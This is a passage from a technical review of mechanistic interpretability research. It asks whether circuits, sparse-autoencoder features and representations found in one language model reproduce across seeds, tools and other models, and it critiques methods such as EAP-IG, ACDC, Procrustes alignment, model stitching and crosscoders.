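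For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that contained it and varied everything else. He recorded the outputs of every MLP layer at the last token and kept the units whose absolute activation exceeded 0.5 on all the prompts. He repeated this with prompts that used the keyword in another role, such as inside a comment, and removed the units that responded to both sets of prompts. The concept fraction is the share of units that remained. If 100 units respond to real "for" loops and 80 of them also respond to the word "for" in comments, the fraction is 0.2. Wilam calls these sets of units circuits, although the method does not trace the connections between the units.

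The constructs with the highest concept fractions were largely the same in both models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The models differed in where the concept-specific units were and how the sets grew from layer to layer.

| | Qwen (28 layers) | DeepSeek (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the concept fraction peaks | About 19 for Python, 17 for Rust | 6 to 7 for both |
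| Sets for six simple Python keywords | Spike at layers 2 to 3 | Almost empty until layers 10 to 12, then steady growth |
| Average concept fraction, Rust and Python | 0.215 and 0.074 | 0.201 and 0.097 |
| Equivalent constructs that share units across the two languages | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The peaks differ in depth even relative to each model's number of layers. Qwen's is about two thirds of the way through the model and DeepSeek's about a fifth. Wilam concludes that a list of concepts measured on one model is a useful guide to another, but that anyone using a technique aimed at a particular layer has to find the right layer again in each model.

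The advice is sensible, but the measurements behind it have weaknesses. Wilam applied the same cut-off of 0.5 to both models, although the overall scale of a model's activations is arbitrary. Multiplying everything that an RMSNorm transformer writes into its residual stream by ten would barely change its output, but many more units would pass the cut-off, probably in earlier layers. Some of the difference in build-up could therefore come from scale. The location of DeepSeek's peak is also uncertain, because its sets for the six simple keywords are almost empty at layers 6 and 7. Fractions of such small sets mean little, since one unit left over from a set of two gives 0.5.

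The agreement between the rankings may partly reflect the prompts. Wilam attributes the concept fraction to how ambiguous a keyword is. That ambiguity is a property of the programming language, so two models could agree on the fraction without processing the construct in the same way. In Qwen, simple Python keywords such as "import" had much higher fractions than control-flow constructs (0.314 against 0.090), but in DeepSeek the two groups were about equal (0.144 against 0.151).

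Wilam's causal evidence comes only from Qwen on Python. He set the concept-specific units to zero and checked whether this hurt the model's predictions more on real uses of the construct than on the comparison prompts. He also checked whether that difference was larger than when he removed the same number of random units. Four constructs passed clearly (import, try, while and assert) and two passed marginally. The break construct failed because removing random units had a larger effect.

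The study's main limitation is that it compares only two models. Any two models will differ in some way, and nobody can tell from a single pair whether a gap of 12 layers is typical. The agreement between the models is also limited evidence, because the second model provides only one test of a pattern found in the first. By the formula for retrained copies, up to 95 per cent of models could still lack the pattern after one successful test. Wilam acknowledges that two models can't show which factor caused a difference, and proposes testing a third model next.

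### Matching features between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from the features that sparse autoencoders extract and asked whether two models arrange them in similar ways, even if the individual directions differ.

They first paired the features by the correlation of their activations, as Gurnee and colleagues had paired neurons. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features matched the same partner.

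Next they compared the directions of the paired features, using two measures that ignore rotation. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the directions with little variation, finds the combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate best with the other's, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every two features in each model and correlates the two lists. RSA gives a high score if, for example, the features for "king" and "queen" are close together and far from "cabinet" in both models.

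As a baseline, the team paired the same features at random and recalculated the scores. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight models from Google, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but SVCCA can stretch the space as well as rotate it to find a match. The lower RSA score suggests that the distances between features agree only loosely across the two models.

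The random-pairing baseline is particularly important for small groups of features. Between two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, while random pairings of the same features scored 0.15. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 country features scored 0.39 and random pairings scored 0.17, a gap that could be due to chance.

These scores describe a minority of the features, since the filters typically left about 20 per cent of the feature pairs, and only 7 per cent in a comparison of two Llama models, where the SVCCA score was 0.3. The models may not share the other features, or the mismatch may come from the autoencoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that identically trained autoencoders can learn different features. The model pairs in the main experiments also came from the same developer and had to use the same tokenizer, so the study provides little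 evidence about models with less in common.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids the pairing step by training one autoencoder on four models. Adapters first translate each model's activations into a shared space, and the autoencoder then describes each input with 32 active features out of 32,768. For the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 when measured against all the features active in either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, an open language model not used to train the autoencoder.

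Two random sets of 32 features would have almost no overlap, but some features are active on many inputs, so a fairer baseline would be the overlap between models reading different texts. The adapters also complicate the interpretation, because a high overlap shows that a translation between the models exists, but part of the agreement may come from the translation itself.

### Do larger models converge?

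Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even across architectures and between language and image models. They propose that this happens because the models all approach the same statistical model of the world that produced their data. If this is right, differences between current models should shrink with scale, and findings about representations should become easier to reuse.

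Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from a flaw in the measures. One problem is that width inflates CKA, the measure Bali used on residual streams. When a model has many more coordinates than there are inputs, each input resembles almost no other input, even if the activations are random. Two unrelated wide models therefore have nearly the same table of similarities and get a high score.

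The other problem is that deeper models are more likely to produce a good match by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, the team shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time as the new zero and rescaled the rest:

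corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if this is negative

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. They also used a measure of shared neighbours, which finds the ten inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many of the ten are the same. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after correction. The models became more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

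Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures of neighbourhoods and of overall similarity also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. The main experiment used language models from three families and compared language with images, so it is only indirect evidence about how two language models compare.

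### Convergence or similar conditions

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, accept that many networks have similar representations but reject the idea that these networks are approaching a single best model of the world. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. Bees, for example, can see ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective, and that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap.

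On this view, current networks resemble one another because developers built them under similar conditions. Image models, for example, learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, and often from categories people named. To find out how far the resemblance extends, researchers would have to compare networks built under much less similar conditions.

The two hypotheses also give different explanations of why networks differ. If all capable systems approach one optimum, the remaining differences should be errors or noise. If each system adapts to its own constraints, many differences should be systematic and useful. Bosch and colleagues point to bats and dolphins, which navigate by echoes, and to networks for recognising dog breeds and tumours, which detect different features though neither is a worse model of the world. Many image networks also rely on texture where humans rely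 more on shape.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that every capable system ends up with the same representations. They are weaker evidence against the claim that systems would do so given unlimited capacity and data, because a bee has neither. Bosch and colleagues doubt that the differences would disappear even then, but they consider that question a distraction from explaining the differences we can observe. They accept that some universal representations may exist, so the disagreement is mainly about how common and important these are.

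Language models train on overlapping text and learn the same next-token task, so both hypotheses predict considerable similarity between them, and existing comparisons can't be used to choose between the hypotheses. Neither hypothesis easily explains why retrained copies of a model differ. The copies have the same capacity, data and objective, but the heads in their middle layers still match poorly. Bosch and colleagues include the effects of random starting weights among their systematic differences, but it is hard to describe those weights as a constraint to which a network adapts.

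### What similar representations imply about circuits

A representation is what a model has encoded at some point in its computation, and a circuit is how the model produces or uses it. Two models can have the same representation but different circuits. For example, after the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", a model should predict "are", and two models might both encode at "cabinet" that the subject is plural. In one, a single head could copy this directly from "keys". In the other, one head could copy it to "on" and a later head could move it to "cabinet". Comparing activations at "cabinet" would not reveal this difference, but disabling the head that reads from "on" would damage only the second model.

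Networks can also implement the same algorithm in different ways. The small networks Chughtai studied appeared to use one family of circuits with different representations, and Pythia's name-copying algorithm persisted even when the attention heads carrying it out changed.

Similar neighbourhoods are even weaker evidence that a circuit carries over, because a circuit usually reads a particular direction. Suppose one model places the words "one", "two", "eight" and "nine" at 1, 2, 8 and 9 along some direction, and another places them at 1, 2, −9 and −8. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but a unit that becomes active above 5 would respond to "eight" and "nine" in the first model and to none of the four words in the second.

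Similar representations help researchers decide where to look. If two models both encode that a subject is plural, each must have some circuit that computes this, and a researcher who has found one can hypothesize that the other works the same way. Confirming the hypothesis takes interventions in both models. Tigges and colleagues intervened in every model whose algorithm they compared, while Wilam intervened only in Qwen.

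## Whether the tools find the same circuit twice

Researchers now often find circuits in language models with software that scores a model's internal connections and keeps the important ones. If changing the prompts or a setting changes the circuit the software finds, circuits from two models may differ for that reason alone. Researchers need to know how much the results vary on a single model before they attribute a difference to the models themselves.

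### How edge attribution patching picks a circuit

Many studies use edge attribution patching (EAP) or a variant of it. EAP treats a transformer as a network in which an edge connects two components, each an attention head or MLP layer, if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote into the residual stream. An edge matters if the model's answer changes when the later component receives the earlier component's output from a corrupted prompt instead of from the original prompt.

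Researchers can measure this exactly by rerunning the model for each edge, but there are too many edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 in Pythia-410M. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two runs per edge per prompt. With 1,000 prompts, that makes about 161 million runs for this one small model. EAP estimates the effects instead:

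1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and on a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink. Record every component's output in both runs.
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
3. Compute the gradient of that number at every component's input, which says how much the number would change if the input changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives all the gradients.
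4. Score each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results.
5. Average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages, up to a chosen size or threshold.

For the edge from component *u* to component *v*, step 4 is:

score = (*u*'s corrupted output − *u*'s clean output) · (gradient at *v*'s input)

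Suppose *u* outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, so the change is (−2, 1). If the gradient at *v*'s input is (0.5, −0.25), the score is −2·0.5 + 1·(−0.25) = −1.25. EAP predicts that patching this edge would reduce the model's preference for "Mary" by 1.25.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the gradient stays the same from the clean activation to the corrupted one, which is often false. Suppose the model's preference for "Mary" rises one for one with an activation *z* until *z* reaches 1, and is flat after that. If *z* is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the preference by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

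EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts' values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1/3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives the correct answer, −1. One version of EAP-IG takes the points between the two activations, as in this example, and another takes them between the two prompts' input vectors.

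The last step uses a cut-off on a continuous score to decide whether to keep each edge. If two edges average 0.50 and 0.49 and the cut-off falls between them, a slightly different set of prompts can change which one is kept, even though neither edge's importance has changed much.

### How much the circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, all of which Tigges and colleagues had also used.

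When edges in GPT-2 small were measured exactly, without EAP's approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. The model therefore relies on an edge much more for some prompts than for others. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds noise to the variation already in the model.

They then reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on 100 resampled sets of prompts. Each set was drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, so it repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits as Tigges and colleagues had, but counted edges. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

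| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two 20-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 edges. The order of the rows is odd, because new prompts should vary at least as much as a reshuffled set of old ones. Méloux and his co-authors suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording even though particular edges vary. The averages may also cover different tasks, since the team didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

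Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The settings differed in how they combined scores across prompts (sum or median) and in what replaced the clean activation (an average or the activation from the corrupted prompt). Both choices look minor, and the two circuits matched the model about equally well, with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. Anyone comparing circuits from two papers would have to check these settings first.

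These figures may overstate how unstable a carefully built circuit is. On the other two tasks in the same comparison, the circuits had between 3 and 25 edges and gave a different answer from the model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. A method would be expected to have trouble settling on one circuit when none of its candidates explains the behaviour. The team also acknowledges that the overlap measure counts every edge equally, so variation in the surrounding edges could hide a stable core. But the Llama models varied more than GPT-2 small, which suggests that the instability will persist in larger models.

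### When several explanations pass every test

Using more prompts would reduce sampling noise, but it wouldn't solve non-identifiability, where the tests accept several incompatible explanations however much data there is. Non-identifiability would likely make results unstable, though instability can have other causes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in a network small enough that they could run every possible subnetwork by itself. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly.

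Each of the 85 perfect subnetworks could be interpreted in many ways. The team interpreted a unit as a logic gate by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a unit that adds its two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as 1, the unit computes OR, and if only 2 does, it computes AND. Both interpretations fit the activations. The perfect subnetworks had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

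The opposite strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for it in the network. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the team counted 56 such formulas for a network of this depth. They tried two. For each, they looked for units that could represent the formula's intermediate values, replaced those units' activations with activations from a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements.

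When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

The XOR result may not carry over to language models, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The team also found that training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so a model trained on many tasks may have fewer valid explanations. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

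They also discuss a more pragmatic answer, that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets you predict and control the model. That is reasonable for someone working on one model. It is less satisfactory for comparing two, because if two rival explanations both fit both models, a researcher could settle on one in model A and the other in model B.

### Different circuits that do the same work

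Makou and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt in their copying task contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. They drew the words for each prompt either from one of four bands, based on how often words occur in Pythia's training text, or from a mixture weighted by frequency.

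They searched for circuits with ACDC, a slower method than EAP. ACDC takes each edge in turn, feeds it the activation from a corrupted prompt, and deletes it if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. They ran three searches in each of five conditions on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed, but circuits from repeated searches in the same band differed nearly as much. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. The gap is statistically reliable, but a researcher who ran only one search per band could not have seen how small it was. Accuracy hardly varied between searches in the same band. Across the five models, a circuit did 0.99 to 1.02 times as well on another search's prompts as on its own.

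To test whether the edges specific to one band helped only on that band, the team added them to the core of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others, so edges found for rare words helped the model copy common words almost as much as rare ones. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of what the full circuits added to the core. Majority voting over repeated searches is therefore a practical way to separate stable structure from noise.

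The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on the two bands of more common words, but circuits from the common-word bands reached only 72 per cent on the rare-word bands. The team attributes this imbalance to the rare-word circuits being larger, with more edges. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger and the imbalance didn't recur, which supports this explanation.

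The tests might have found no difference here only because they could not detect one. To check, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms use different components, but they would miss differences inside a component.

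Circuits for the same task do sometimes differ in substance. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), averaging scores over examples can mix several mechanisms into one circuit. In one of its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on prompts with three operands also worked on prompts with two, but the circuit found on two-operand prompts worked only on those. Researchers can't distinguish this case from Makou's by overlap alone, so they have to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

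Results also depend on how strictly researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a chosen component, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under the looser test, two models' circuits could both look complete even if the selected connections explained little in either model.

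### Circuits that turn up for every task

A method can also be consistent merely because it returns much the same circuit for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

Each task had 1,000 prompts, and each prompt's circuit was the top 10 per cent of components for that prompt. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The same procedure was applied to individual MLP neurons, and everything was repeated with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's gradient with a different backward signal.

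The study measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the fall in accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowered it by 59 points on average, the specificity gap would be one point.

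| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For most tasks, removing the component circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, but it hurt every other task about equally. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, which plausibly do general work that every task needs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but hardly recurred from one prompt to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders did little better than neurons in the one model tested, Gemma-2-2B.

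Li and Subramani also found that the circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

If an addition circuit consists mostly of MLP layers that every task uses, finding it in two models may show only that both models need their MLP layers. A fairer comparison would test whether one model's addition circuit resembles the other model's addition circuit more than it resembles the other model's circuit for an unrelated task.

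### Features that depend on the seed, and features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because they are networks with random starting weights of their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. In one case, where the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds.

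Paulo and Belrose found the same effect in several layers of three language models. It was stronger for autoencoders that use TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, than for an older design that uses ReLU and penalises the total activation. They conclude that an autoencoder breaks up a model's activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

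If two autoencoders trained on the same model learn mostly different features, we should expect poor matching between two models even if the models are alike. This affects how to interpret comparisons between models such as those of Lan and colleagues, whose filters discarded most feature pairs. Someone could check by training two autoencoders on one model, applying the same filters, and using the result as the ceiling for matches between models.

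Features can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability typically has a language model describe what activates a feature, then scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. These scores didn't distinguish the trained models from the random ones.

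An autoencoder can find readable features even in a transformer with random weights, probably because the transformer still receives real text. Its activations depend on which token it is reading, so the autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "Monday" even though the model has learned nothing about days. Two models could therefore both yield a readable "Monday" feature even if training taught them nothing in common. A study of shared features needs to show that features match better between trained models than between untrained models reading the same text.

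### A common benchmark

These results are hard to weigh partly because studies use different tasks, models and scoring rules. Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to address this by running competing methods on the same tasks and models and scoring them the same way. One part covers methods that locate the important components and connections, and another covers methods that find where a model represents a particular variable.

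Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs has the best average score on MIB, with other attribution methods close behind. The ranking was different on their own copying task, where ACDC's circuits in the four larger Pythia models gave the right answer on 88 to 96 per cent of prompts, and EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so on 2 to 15 per cent. A method's average rank on a benchmark therefore only weakly predicts how it will do on a new task or at a different circuit size.

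A method can score well on reproducing the model's behaviour without finding stable circuits. EAP-IG leads on MIB, but its circuits changed a lot in the resampling experiments. Both results can be right, because very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour equally well.

### Controls for a claim that two models differ

Suppose a researcher reports that model A solves a task using a step that model B lacks. The simplest check is to repeat the search many times in each model on resampled prompts and count how often the step appears. If it appears in 19 of 20 searches in A and 1 of 20 in B, noise in the method is unlikely to explain the difference. If the counts are 12 and 8, noise is a likely explanation. Counting steps is easier than comparing edges, because comparing edges requires first matching the heads in the two models.

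Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. The figure is worth reporting, but it shouldn't settle whether a circuit is stable. Makou's repeated searches would have fallen short of 0.8 in all five models even though the circuits performed equally well, so under this rule, harmless substitutions would count as failures.

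The two searches should use the same kind of prompts, scoring method and substitute activations, and should aim for the same accuracy rather than the same number of edges. On Makou's task, EAP-IG circuits had to be 1.5 times the size of ACDC's to reach half of the full model's accuracy in the smallest Pythia, and five times the size in the largest. With a fixed edge count, the larger model's circuit would look incomplete and might seem to lack a step that the limit had cut off.

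If the tool still doesn't find the step in B, the researcher should look for it directly, because a search that keeps only some of several interchangeable routes can leave out a head that performs the step. Patching the heads in B that behave most like those in A is a better test of whether the step is missing than relying on the tool's output.

The comparison also needs cases with known answers. Random circuits of the same size, circuits for unrelated tasks and untrained models show how much similarity to expect without a shared mechanism. A pair of models built to use different mechanisms shows whether the method can detect a real difference.

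Even a real difference between models A and B may be no larger than the difference between two copies of A trained from different seeds, so a claim about its cause requires several copies of each model. This takes a lot of computing. Makou's extractions used about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or nearly ten each, in models with at most 1.4 billion weights.

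## Ways to reuse a finding in a newly trained model

Suppose a researcher has explained a circuit in one model, and the developer then trains a replacement. The researcher could translate the finding by fitting a map between the two models' activations and using it to carry features over to the new model. If the researcher knows what makes the circuit form during training, they could instead predict whether the new model will have it. The remaining option is to search the new model with automated tools, without relying on the old result.

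### Fitting a rotation between two runs

Rotating a model's residual stream, along with everything that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the output unchanged. Two training runs might therefore contain the same features in differently rotated coordinates. To find the rotation, a researcher runs the same text through both models and records the stream at the same layer in each. Here is an invented example with two coordinates and three tokens:

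| Token | Old model | New model | New model after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| sat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| mat | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−3, −1) |

Suppose a feature in the old model is active when the first coordinate exceeds 2, so it responds to "cat". The same test never succeeds when applied directly to the new model, because the first coordinates there are 0, −1 and 1. After the rotation that sends (*a*, *b*) to (*b*, −*a*), the feature responds to "cat" again.

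Real activations never line up exactly, so researchers look for the rotation that leaves the smallest total squared error. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Put the activations in two tables with one row per token, *X* for the new model and *Y* for the old one, and subtract each column's average. Singular value decomposition then splits the product of the tables into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation:

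*X*ᵀ*Y* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

Dropping the stretch Σ gives the best rotation, *R* = *UV*ᵀ, which may include a reflection. Multiplying the new model's activations by *R* expresses them in the old model's coordinates. Multiplying an old feature direction by *R*ᵀ gives the matching direction in the new model.

### What a rotation carries over

McCann tried this first on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights. The model reads strings made of three kinds of brackets and, at each position, outputs the type of bracket, the number still open, and whether the string is valid so far. McCann trained five copies from independent starting weights, applied a sparse autoencoder from one copy to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 without a rotation, which is worse than guessing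 the average, and between 0.965 and 0.987 with one.

The result was similar for nine runs of Pythia-70M. Depending on the layer, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without a rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 with one. The fitted rotations also looked random, since their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00. At this scale, the coordinates of a direction in one run seem to give no information about its coordinates in another.

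The reconstruction scores overstate how well individual features transfer. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same average and covariance as real activations. A rotation that matched only the average and covariance would score nearly as well as one that matched every feature.

A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two runs was at most 0.08 without a rotation. With a rotation, it was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation helps, but many features still have no good counterpart.

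Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run and compared the directions the autoencoders use to write each feature back into the stream. Without any rotation to align them, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would usually be below 0.2. McCann argues that the writing directions agree and only the reading directions have rotated, but a rotation of the stream should turn both. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept much of that starting point. Until someone rules this out, the similarity is weak evidence of shared features.

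Even a perfect match between features would not carry over the circuit that computes them. In another set of bracket models, which shared their input and output weights, McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that best aligned each copy's weights with the first model's. McCann then used the first model to predict how much removing each of ten components would hurt the aligned copy. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, although all the copies did the task almost perfectly. The copies seem to differ in how much each component contributes to the task.

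McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to the stream to push a model's output a certain way. A common way to make one is to subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, such as negative sentences from positive ones. McCann built three such vectors on one Pythia-70M run and applied them unchanged to other runs, where they disturbed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original. McCann recommends rotating a vector before using it in another run. It is sensible to predict that this would help, but the steering experiments used only unrotated vectors, so the abstract overstates the results by listing steering vectors among the things a rotation transfers.

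### Moving features between models of different sizes

A rotation requires two streams of the same width. For models of different widths, researchers can fit an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. An affine map can stretch and squash the space as well as rotate it, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the models are alike.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of a smaller and a larger model in each of three model families. They paired a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated best with its own. They then trained one map in each direction, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't return the original.

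With the maps, a computation can start in one model and finish in the other. The table gives the average prediction error.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

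The team describes this performance as close to that of the original models, which is fair for GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium. But every combination did worse than the weaker of its two models. The maps preserve much, but not all, of what the later layers need.

A sparse autoencoder transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B without further training left between 21 and 42 per cent of the variance unexplained, too much for careful work. A transferred autoencoder was useful, however, as a starting point for training a new one. In the Pythia pair, this reached high explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps between the models.

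The steering test used vectors meant to make the Gemma models answer in another language. The team took the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text, moved it to the other model, and ran 163 prompts that didn't ask for the language. The transferred vectors worked on average, but results varied by language, from about as good as the model's own vectors to barely any effect. They tended to work better for more common languages. Steering towards general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

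A transferred direction can also have new effects. The team found a feature in GPT-2 small that deactivates one attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text. The transferred feature did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also made another head more active, an effect the team calls somewhat mysterious. A researcher who transferred the feature to switch off the first head would also have changed the second.

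Each pair came from one family and shared a tokenizer, so these results show how translation works under favourable conditions.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so there is no need to fit a map between them afterwards. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with two inputs and two outputs. Each model has its own encoder, and the two encoders together produce a single list of feature activations for a piece of text. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the list. Every feature therefore has one activation and a direction in each model, so the dictionary can also be used to translate feature directions between the models.

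Researchers judge whether two models share a feature by comparing the lengths of its directions in each model. The usual measure is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths in models A and B. This gives 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when *b* is 0. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares base models with fine-tuned versions of them, treats features with values near 0.5 as shared and those with values near 1 as specific to the base model.

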